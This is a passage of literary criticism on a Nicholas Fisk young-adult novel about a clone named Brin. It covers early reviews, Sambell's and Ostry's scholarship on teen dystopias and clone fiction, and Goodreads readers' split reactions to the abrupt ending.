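Specialist critics reviewed the novel early. Author Wars lists a review by Clute in the journal *Foundation* for February 1981 and, for the American edition, one by Margaret P. Esmonde in *Science Fiction & Fantasy Book Review* for July and August 1982. Esmonde had already written an essay on post-catastrophe novels for young readers. In their SF Encyclopedia entry, Clute and Langford write that the book "gravely and movingly concentrates on its emotionally torn protagonist".

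Sambell (1996), in *The Use of Future Fictional Time in Novels for Young Readers*, a doctoral thesis on dystopias for teenagers, lists the novel among her primary sources. She calls the list a sample of well over a hundred such books, so she may not discuss this one. Her general argument is that Aldous Huxley, George Orwell and William Golding use extinction as a warning and leave readers to infer hope. Children's writers feel responsible for pointing their readers to a better world, so they typically put the hope into the story, often by having a child transform a society that the rest of the book has shown to be unchangeable. She thinks this makes the hope look naive.

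If Brin dies, Fisk has mostly followed the adult pattern. His hero changes himself but apparently can't reform the Seniors, and the visions and the command would be the only remaining consolation of the kind Sambell expects in a children's book. The novel also differs from much of the later fiction about clones. Elaine Ostry's 2004 essay *Is He Still Human? Are You?* describes young adult novels in which teenagers learn of their artificial origins and then affirm that they are human. Brin learns of his own origins so late that he has little time to do this.

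About 70 per cent of the book's 214 ratings on Goodreads are four or five stars, but readers disagree about the ending. Chie was too haunted by it to want to reread the book. Stephen thought it was untypical of children's fiction and that this added to the novel's power. Jaq found it "most arresting" and was still trying to puzzle it out. Mir enjoyed most of the novel but thought the last quarter made little sense and the story was "all set-up and then -- fizzle". Mir suggested that Fisk may have been short of pages.

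Mir's complaint is fair if Fisk does fit the termination, the rescue, Brin's discovery, several deaths and a set of visions into the last quarter of such a short book. Sambell argues that fiction is more likely to expand young minds when writers trust readers to think about what they leave unstated. Fisk does trust them, but the readers who couldn't tell what had happened may have needed a few more pages before they could think about what it meant.
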